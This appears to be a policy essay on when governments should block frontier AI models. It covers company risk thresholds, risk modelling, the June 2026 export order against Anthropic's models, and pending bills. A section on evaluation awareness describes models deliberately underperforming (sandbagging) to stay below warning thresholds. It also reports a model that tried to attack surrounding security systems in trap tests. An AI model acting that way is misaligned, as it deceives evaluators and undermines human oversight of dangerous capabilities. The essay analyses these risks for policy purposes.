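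| Step | OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold | Anthropic's threshold for new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | Consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse |
| Scenario | An attacker, or the model acting without permission, breaks into well-protected systems | A well-funded team develops a new weapon without a leading specialist |
| Capability | Finds and exploits unknown flaws, or runs a whole new attack | Replaces the specialist |
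| Evidence | Test scores and experts' trials | Tests and written arguments, with no score fixed in the policy |
| Decision | Release if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Weigh the remaining risk against the benefits |

Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report with the evidence and its reasoning on whether the benefits justify the risks. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer make the decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and a separate trust must also approve.

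The first version of the policy was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one company stopped and others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a real difficulty for a company acting alone, but a weaker reason for a government to hold back, because a government can restrict every company in its territory at once.

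According to Webull's summary of the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic has since decided to act as though its models have crossed the lower biological threshold but not the higher one. The company also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Outsiders cannot tell from these words whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold, or how far it would have to rise before Anthropic stopped. British nuclear regulators use similar phrases but attach a yearly probability to each.

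A threshold also protects people only if the safeguards it triggers are running. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters did not cover contractors' conversations until April 2026. A risk estimate that assumed the filters covered every conversation would have been wrong for 11 months.

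Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure, with "critical capability levels" and early-warning tests meant to detect when a model is approaching one. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if the help it gives people with low or medium resources would add expected harm on a severe scale. Because this definition includes expected harm, Google DeepMind would have to estimate how many people would try to use such weapons and how often they would succeed to apply it literally.

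### An outside assessment

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI graded twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Its staff scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded a supporting quotation and a reason for each score. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

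Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the most harm it will accept and how likely that harm may be. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. SaferAI wants each company to state a tolerance and link two measurements to it. For example, if a model scored above a set level on a test of dangerous ability, its safeguards would have to pass a set test, and the company would have to pause if they failed.

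The scores measure what companies promise, and a company could behave better or worse than it promises. Anthropic's 34% score predates the 2026 rewrite. SaferAI took its ideal from a proposal that some of the same researchers helped write, and another group might have weighted the criteria differently. The finding about risk tolerance is more robust than the rankings, because anyone can check whether a framework contains a number.

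Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley had made related proposals earlier that year in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They advised companies and governments to set limits well below the point where harm becomes intolerable. They also wanted developers to compare a model with an appropriate baseline, estimate both the likelihood and the severity of harm, and involve outsiders in choosing the limit. They preferred setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now to waiting until after a disaster to set better ones.

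OpenAI measures how much a model helps with biological threats against the tools available in 2021. For its higher threshold, Anthropic uses a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed dates prevent a company from excusing a dangerous model on the grounds that a rival's is just as dangerous. But a government considering a ban also needs a current baseline, so that it counts only the deaths the ban would prevent.

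The Berkeley researchers defined intolerable risk very broadly, to include discrimination, toxic content and economic disruption as well as weapons. These may all deserve regulation, but a threshold for biased hiring software would need different evidence from one for a pandemic virus, and probably a different remedy.

### Three uncertain numbers

To get from a capability to expected deaths, analysts need a risk model. A simple version of the one that Anterola and colleagues used for deliberate misuse is

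*D* = *A* × *u* × *L*

where *A* is the number of serious attempts per year, *u* is the extra chance of success that the AI model gives each attempt, and *L* is the number of deaths per success. *D* is then the number of extra deaths to expect each year. Suppose experts can estimate each factor only to within a factor of ten. These figures are invented.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
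| Attempts per year | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Added chance of success | 0.1% | 0.32% | 1% |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 | 3,200 | 10,000 |
| Expected extra deaths per year | 1 | 32 | 1,000 |

The highest estimate is a thousand times the lowest. If the law banned models that add more than 100 expected deaths a year, the middle estimate for this model would be well below the limit, but the high estimate would be ten times the limit.

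The three factors are unlikely to all be at the top of their ranges unless they rise together. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true figure, and that figures near the middle are more likely (technically, a lognormal distribution). If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the 90% range for the answer shrinks to between about 4 and 230 deaths a year. If they move together perfectly, it stays at 1 to 1,000. The average, which a few very bad possibilities pull upwards, is about 66 deaths a year with independent errors and about 287 with perfectly linked ones. The same expert estimates would therefore put the model below the legal limit or well above it, depending on how the errors are assumed to be related.

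*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published in September 2026, includes that assumption among the problems discussed at a workshop of 22 experts. Most current risk models treat their factors as independent, although an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. A better chance of success might also attract more attackers. The factors are probably neither independent nor perfectly linked. Measuring the links soon becomes impractical as factors are added, because five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45.

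Better evidence would narrow the range. If researchers could narrow one factor to a twofold range, the thousandfold span would fall to two-hundredfold, and doing so for all three would reduce it to eightfold. The added chance of success is probably the easiest to study. Researchers can recruit novices, give half of them the AI model and see who completes a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of making a weapon. Such trials need many participants. If 20% of the novices with the model succeeded and 10% of those without it, the result with 50 people in each group would be consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage to an advantage of about 24 percentage points. With 500 in each group, it would be consistent with an advantage of about 6 to 14 points.

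Even a large trial would show only how much the model helps with the laboratory task. Someone would still have to estimate how much that helps an attacker produce a finished weapon. Police and intelligence records could help estimate the number of attempts, but attackers hide, and their numbers may change as models improve. Past outbreaks and studies of vaccines and hospital capacity could help estimate the number of deaths, although a new pathogen might not resemble any earlier one.

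The workshop participants raised the deeper difficulty that estimates of harm from AI are hard to check. Insurers can compare a model of flood damage with records of floods, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, and the estimates are meant to prevent any. A risk model also covers only the scenarios its builders thought of, so its total may be too low even if every number in it is right. The participants suggested building several risk models on different assumptions. If all of them rank one safeguard above another, a company can act on the ranking without knowing the true number of deaths, but applying a ban that depends on a limit of 100 deaths requires the number itself.

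### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that the test scores reflect what a model can do. A model may behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it deliberately does badly, they call it sandbagging. Suppose a company treats a score of 60% on a weapons test as a warning, and a model could score 76%. If the model deliberately fails a quarter of the tasks it could have done, it scores 57% and does not trigger the warning.

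A high score on a test of ability is stronger evidence than a low one, provided the model had no access to the answers. A model can deliberately score below its ability, but it can't easily fake success at a task such as breaking into a browser. OpenAI treats such results as a minimum for this reason, and because better tools may later let the same model do more.

A bad result on a behavioural test is more reliable than a good one. OpenAI built a test with traps that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems when its assigned task was too hard. Astra's predecessor tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI had trained Astra to respect such limits, so the improvement may well be real, but a model that recognised the traps would also have avoided them. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot guarantee future safety, partly because AI may become increasingly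 able to detect and manipulate testing.

Ruling out a capability has also become harder for other reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that being confident of this required "more subjective" assessments than the company would like. The current version of that threshold is unusually precise. A model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI research progresses twice as fast as it otherwise would. If a normal year multiplied the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81. Those figures measure how fast AI is improving, but they are of little use for estimating how many people might die.

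### Why training compute is a poor substitute

A regulator could avoid testing problems by counting the computation used in training, which a model can't change by underperforming on a test. But the count is a poor guide to danger. The Berkeley researchers point out that there is no standard way to measure it. It also doesn't change when new tools make a finished model more dangerous. And if the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as in the estimate that Carlsmith cites, a dangerous model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could take 10²⁵ in a little over two years and fall below a fixed limit.

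### Whether to set a numerical limit

SaferAI's researchers give two good reasons for a company to publish the maximum risk it will accept. If it doesn't, its choice of safeguards implicitly determines how much risk it accepts, and outsiders cannot examine that choice. A published figure also makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standards. If Anthropic had defined "low" as less than one chance in 10,000 a year, it would have struggled to change the definition later without anyone noticing.

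A limit is less useful if the company can choose its own estimate. When the range runs from 1 to 1,000 deaths, an analyst can honestly reach almost any conclusion, and the figure may look more scientific than the judgement it replaced. Some workshop participants feared that detailed risk models would give a false sense of accuracy. The problem is worst for loss of control over AI, which has no close historical precedent and no obvious equivalent of counting attempts.

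These objections are stronger against relying on a single estimate than against having a limit. A regulator could require the high end of the range to fall below the limit, which the workshop paper suggests may be necessary for enforcing thresholds. In the invented example, the model would then fail at 100 deaths a year even if the errors were independent. But it would fail largely because people know so little about it, which reverses the usual presumption that the state must justify coercion. That may be acceptable for a three-month delay while researchers run a trial, but it is much harder to defend for a permanent ban, because a company with a harmless product might never be able to rule out the high estimate.

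### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a slowdown that no law required. He had argued in September that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

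The training delay is set by a date and the research delay by a length of time, but the pause on releases depends on the quality of the filters. This condition concerns safeguards and does not specify a number of deaths or a probability of an attack. Unless Anthropic also sets a target, such as the share of expert attacks that the filters must block, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it has resumed releases too early. The company also did not have to cross any threshold to begin the pause. It had clarified in April that its policy lets it pause whenever it thinks fit, and it is equally free to resume releases.

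Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed Amodei's essay but argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then seeking an international agreement. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks many years of slower development are needed to make the risk very small, so he and Amodei disagree about how much a given delay reduces risk, as well as how much risk to accept.

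Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, but in a passage that Lifland quotes he added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition for stopping altogether is very hard to meet, because someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 30% could still believe that a safe outcome was possible.

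## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department forbade the company to offer them to foreigners without a licence. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. The department lifted the restriction 18 days after imposing it, and never said publicly how much harm it feared or how likely that harm was. Less than six months after the order, Anthropic slowed its own work.

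### From 50 partners to the general public

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its model Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), the company instead gave it to about 50 partners to use for defence, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

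Anthropic then wanted to give more companies access to the model, and the White House refused. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that Anthropic complied, although it wasn't clear that the White House had any legal power over the matter. The European Union had been pressing Anthropic to give key European firms access, so the refusal also kept the model from people who wanted to protect European systems. No official had publicly threatened a penalty, which makes this a doubtful case of coercion under Nozick's definition.

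On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review, in which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters meant to block help with cyberattacks. American and British government testers had tried to break those safeguards before launch, but they had no power to approve or refuse a release.

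### The letter of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The restriction covered anyone who was not an American citizen or lawful permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's staff. News Times (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening.

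The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was and what happened next.

The fullest defence of the order came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account, in which the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort. Sacks said the weakness enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an unnamed senior official blamed the company's response to the government's concerns.

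Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a very different account, in which the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness that exposed a few minor, known software flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, added that several less capable models, including a rival's, could match what Fable had done in the Amazon report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

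Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models it had tested, so anyone with the report could repeat the comparison. It also reported that testers at the Commerce Department's own AI centre, CAISI, considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the repair. Strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw, but the government has not published evidence that this one was serious.

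### How the controls ended

Lutnick partly reversed the order on June 26. In his second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would reach the wrong users, and that he had found the safeguards appropriate. Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions that the government trusted, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. Fable 5, which had more safeguards than Mythos 5, stayed offline.

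On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the rest of the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to selected organisations, and Anthropic continued to consult the government about adding more. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often.

According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick's public explanation was that the two sides had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. His June 30 letter was a little more specific and, according to Spencer Fane, contained three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic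 broke its commitments. He did not say what change would be enough, and he promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

### Export controls and weapons of mass destruction

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive civilian technology to foreigners. The department usually does this by publishing a rule. It can also privately notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation.

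Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department can send such a letter about any activity it finds may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. It has often done so to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick's letter was still secret when the article appeared, and it seemed possible that he had used this power against Anthropic. If he had, the order would have rested on a danger almost everyone accepts as catastrophic, and the department would have had to connect Fable or Mythos with such a weapon.

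Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the main provision he relied on as a rule about military intelligence. The rule lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick asserted such a risk for China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

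Neither provision requires a catastrophe, or even a death. A Russian military intelligence unit would be a forbidden user even if it wanted Fable only to translate documents. Who gets the technology matters under the rule, but the order fits the rule badly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, a Canadian accountant would have lost access to Fable while an American criminal kept it.

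It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Fable's users send it questions and receive answers, but its weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

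The government could reply that access can eventually transfer some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough, because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the comparable rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States does not cover finished programs. Rozenshtein considers the government's position at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

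### What the government stated

The fullest official account came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, appeared before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on a phone call, referring to press reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said that CAISI assesses such risks, and confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, because the law did not require it.

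The table compares what officials disclosed with the eight parts of a complete threshold.

| Variable | Stated? | What officials disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | No | A concern about foreign military intelligence, with no number of casualties or sum of damage |
| Probability | No | An "unacceptable risk", with no estimate |
| Imminence | No | The order took effect at once, but officials gave no date by which harm might occur |
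| Reversibility | No | Nothing about whether the harm could be repaired |
| Standard of evidence | No | An internal evaluation, with no account of what it had to show |
| Decision-maker | Partly | The Commerce Secretary gave the order, but he named nobody who could overturn it |
| Strength | Yes | A licence for every foreign national, with criminal and civil penalties |
| Duration | No | "Until further notice" |

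Even the answer on strength was misleading, since a licence requirement for foreigners took the models away from Americans as well. Perhaps Lutnick did not expect this, but he should have found out whether the company could tell foreign customers from American ones before giving it 90 minutes to comply.

Without rough figures, nobody outside the government can judge whether the order was worth its cost. Suppose that losing the two models cost Anthropic and its customers $50 million a day, or $900 million over 18 days. (These figures are invented.) If officials feared a cyberattack that would do $10 billion of damage, the order had to reduce the chance of that attack by more than nine percentage points to be worthwhile. For an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage, a reduction of a tenth of a point would have been enough. If other models gave the same help, the order barely reduced the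 chance of either attack. The better filter also has some lasting value, although Anthropic might have built it while Fable stayed online.

### Complying with an unexplained order

A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the order failed basic requirements of the rule of law. People should be able to know the rules, adjust their conduct in advance and expect the same treatment as others in the same position. Anthropic did not know about the restrictions when it released Fable, and other companies that sold models with advanced cyber abilities received no letter.

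Anthropic could obey the order by switching the models off, but Lutnick had not told it what to fix to get them back. The nuclear regulator also relied on a vague legal standard when it issued orders after Three Mile Island in 1979, but it told the plant owners what to fix. Officials acting under a vague statute can therefore still explain their orders.

Four members of Congress from both parties asked for this sort of detail in a June 18 letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the department required, whether other public models had the same ability, and what criteria it would use to lift the restriction. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, which is the main fact the company and Sacks dispute.

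An unexplained order is also hard to challenge in court. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside (The Next Web, 2026). The company could argue that the department had exceeded its powers, but it could hardly dispute a danger that nobody had described. The department withdrew the controls a week later, leaving little for the court to block.

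Other developers could not tell whether they would face a similar order. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, points out that all software, including AI models, has weaknesses that need repair. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, likewise thinks that a rule demanding perfect safeguards might rule out useful frontier models. Anthropic claimed that the government's standard, applied to everyone, would essentially halt new releases. That would be an exaggeration if officials objected only to serious weaknesses, but they had not said how serious a weakness had to be to justify an order.

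The one good reason for some secrecy is that explaining a weakness in public can teach attackers how to use it, as in Bostrom's glass-and-battery story. But this does not explain withholding the details from Anthropic, which had to fix the problem. The four members of Congress had offered to hold a classified meeting.

### Suspicions of retaliation

Some critics suspect that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. In August a federal judge struck down one version of that designation, finding that it violated the company's constitutional rights, but in September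 an appeals court upheld another version, which had been issued under a different law.

Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But the administration soon pressured Anthropic's main rival too. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, but if Sacks is right, it had already turned down a request. The public evidence fits both explanations. A published standard would have made it easier to tell them apart, because outsiders could have checked whether Fable and its rivals met it.

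### Acting before there is a rule

Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable when the Amazon report reached the government. If the weakness had been as grave as Sacks believed, attackers could have exploited it during months of public consultation on a rule. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give the finding of an unacceptable risk some basis in the public record. The firm also notes that the department can still write more precise controls after a quick order. The think tank CEPA criticises this order as blunt but accepts that voluntary frameworks may in practice need coercive powers behind them. Kessler similarly warned Congress that his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if a company did not follow the voluntary path.

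Urgency is a good reason to act on weaker evidence than a permanent ban would need. Anthropic could switch Fable off and on again, so a mistaken order would mean some weeks of lost use, while a mistaken delay might allow a disaster. But urgency does not explain why Lutnick's order had no end date, since adding one takes very little time. The department also had other options. A critic who supports government oversight of AI complained in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the department had chosen the "least answerable instrument" available.

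Mowshowitz had predicted something like this before the June order. He thinks a formal approval system that is hard to abuse and covers only the most advanced models would be good and may already be necessary. In his view, opponents of earlier AI bills had made it politically damaging even to discuss such a system, so the government had prepared nothing when Mythos alarmed it. He argues that governments that fail to prepare end up improvising in a crisis, with results that are worse in every respect. He concedes that the thresholds in past proposals may have been premature, but he thinks any rule for an exponentially improving technology will come either too early or too late.

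The order supports his main point, because Lutnick had to stretch a law about exports to reach a model on an American server. A statute might not have been enough, though. Officials bypassed a review process that was only ten days old, and a law that let them block any "unacceptable risk" would have permitted the same letter. A statute could have required them to give reasons and a judge to examine those reasons, which is roughly what Anthropic asked for. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models, according to Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block models with unacceptable risks, subject to protection against arbitrary decisions.

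### Attempts at a standard since June

After the order, Anthropic noted that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a weakness in a model's safeguards, and it is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal scores a weakness on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. The first criterion would have mattered most in June, since Anthropic's whole defence was that the weakness added nothing. The scale doesn't convert a score into a probability or an amount of damage. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a weakness that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, but a rule meant to prevent such attacks would have to apply before they began.

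Trump's June 2 order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Secrecy may protect the tests, but it also hides the threshold from the public.

In November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) uses the administration's term for AI, but the rule covers access to advanced chips and servers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It took effect on November 19. The rule does not set out when a weakness in a developer's own model would justify another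 letter.

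## Bills in Congress to let the government block a model

Congress could make orders like the one in June less improvised by passing a law that defines when officials may stop a model. By autumn 2026, its members had four proposals to consider.

Two bills that would let the government block a model appeared on July 23. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow a model or shut it down after certain incidents. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which targets systems based on their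 characteristics rather than how much harm they might do. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices.

None of these bills is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on that bill after the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees. Any bill Congress has not passed will lapse in January 2027, when the newly elected members take their seats, but its sponsors can reintroduce it.

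| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures, from a single incident | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, or a loss of control | No figure |
| Probability | "Foreseeable" | "Foreseeable and material" | None, because the incident has already happened | None |
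| Imminence | The risk must be imminent | The risk must be "present or impending" | None, for the same reason | None |
| Decision-maker | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The Commerce Secretary, with court review later | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials | Congress, in advance |
| Burden of proof | The department must persuade a court that owes it no deference | The Secretary must show "adequate evidence" | The department must point to a covered incident | The government must show that a system has a banned trait |
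| Remedy | A block on release or use | Suspension or restriction for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days | A slowdown or shutdown | A ban, and a pause in advanced AI development |

The first two columns use California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, which legislators there chose for a disclosure law without explaining why. No column contains a numerical probability.

### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

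Anthropic's draft grew out of its policy paper, Advanced AI Framework (2026), which proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would check the results.

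A government agency could act on any of four grounds. Three are procedural: a company did not publish the required reports, chose an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. The fourth is that the company or the evaluator found that the company's models pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with their safeguards running. The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models, and in extreme cases it could restrict models already in use.

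The framework does not define "significant", so the fourth ground again leaves open how likely the harm must be. The procedural grounds are much easier to apply. An official does not need to estimate how many people a model might kill to see that the company has not published a report, and the company can end the restriction by publishing it.

The framework also lists ways to keep the agency from abusing its power. Lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for every remedy, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. Imminence appears in the list only as a reason to act faster. If a catastrophic risk were imminent, the agency could immediately impose a temporary remedy, which would lapse unless a court upheld it.

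In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the framework, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any model that did not meet "high standards of safety". American aviation law goes further than any of these proposals. A new airliner cannot carry passengers until the regulator certifies it, and the manufacturer must show that it is safe even if the regulator has no evidence that it would crash. Amodei added that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and might then need stricter rules.

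### The draft that Politico published

The draft bill set a much higher bar. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The draft required imminence for any block, whereas in June imminence had been a reason to let the agency act before a court ruled.

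The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. That list leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons, which California's law covers, and automated AI research, which the draft addresses in other provisions.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives small groups a 1% yearly chance of killing 4,000 people with a virus, but knows of no group that is planning an attack. An agency could reasonably call that a significant risk of catastrophic harm under the June framework, but under the draft the company could reply that no harm was imminent, and a court might well agree.

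The procedure is demanding too. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case that the model was dangerous, separate from anything an evaluator had reported. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. If two specialists thought a model could guide a novice through making a virus and a third did not, the judge would have to decide who was right, even if the department had been reasonable to believe the first two.

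### Objections and Anthropic's reply

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm of not blocking the model. He also argued that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, by preventing state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

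Calvin's second point, about the limit on the states, seems more serious than the first. The limit would remove other ways of stopping a model and leave a federal power that officials might rarely manage to use. A court would consider costs only after finding an imminent risk to more than 50 people, so the judge would hardly forget them, though the one-sided instruction could still decide a close case.

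Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, objected to the draft's rules on evaluators. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, and the companies they judged could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Anthropic had already warned of "evaluator shopping" in its June framework, and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The problem affects the threshold because the draft requires an evaluator who finds an imminent danger to tell the department within 72 hours, and an evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason not to find one.

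*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. He wrote that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, but that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed guarding against abuse, so judges should apply "a meaningful standard". He agreed that the standard could not be so high that nobody ever used the power. The casualty figures came directly from California law, he said, and he thought it was probably time to re-evaluate them. He also promised to rewrite the provisions on state law.

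Anthropic had good reason to worry about abuse. Four months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had given it about 90 minutes to comply with an order that cited no estimate of harm. But Cimino stressed that the draft would leave the government's export controls in place. Officials who could not meet the draft's standard could therefore bypass it by sending another letter like the one in June, without going to court or giving a casualty figure.

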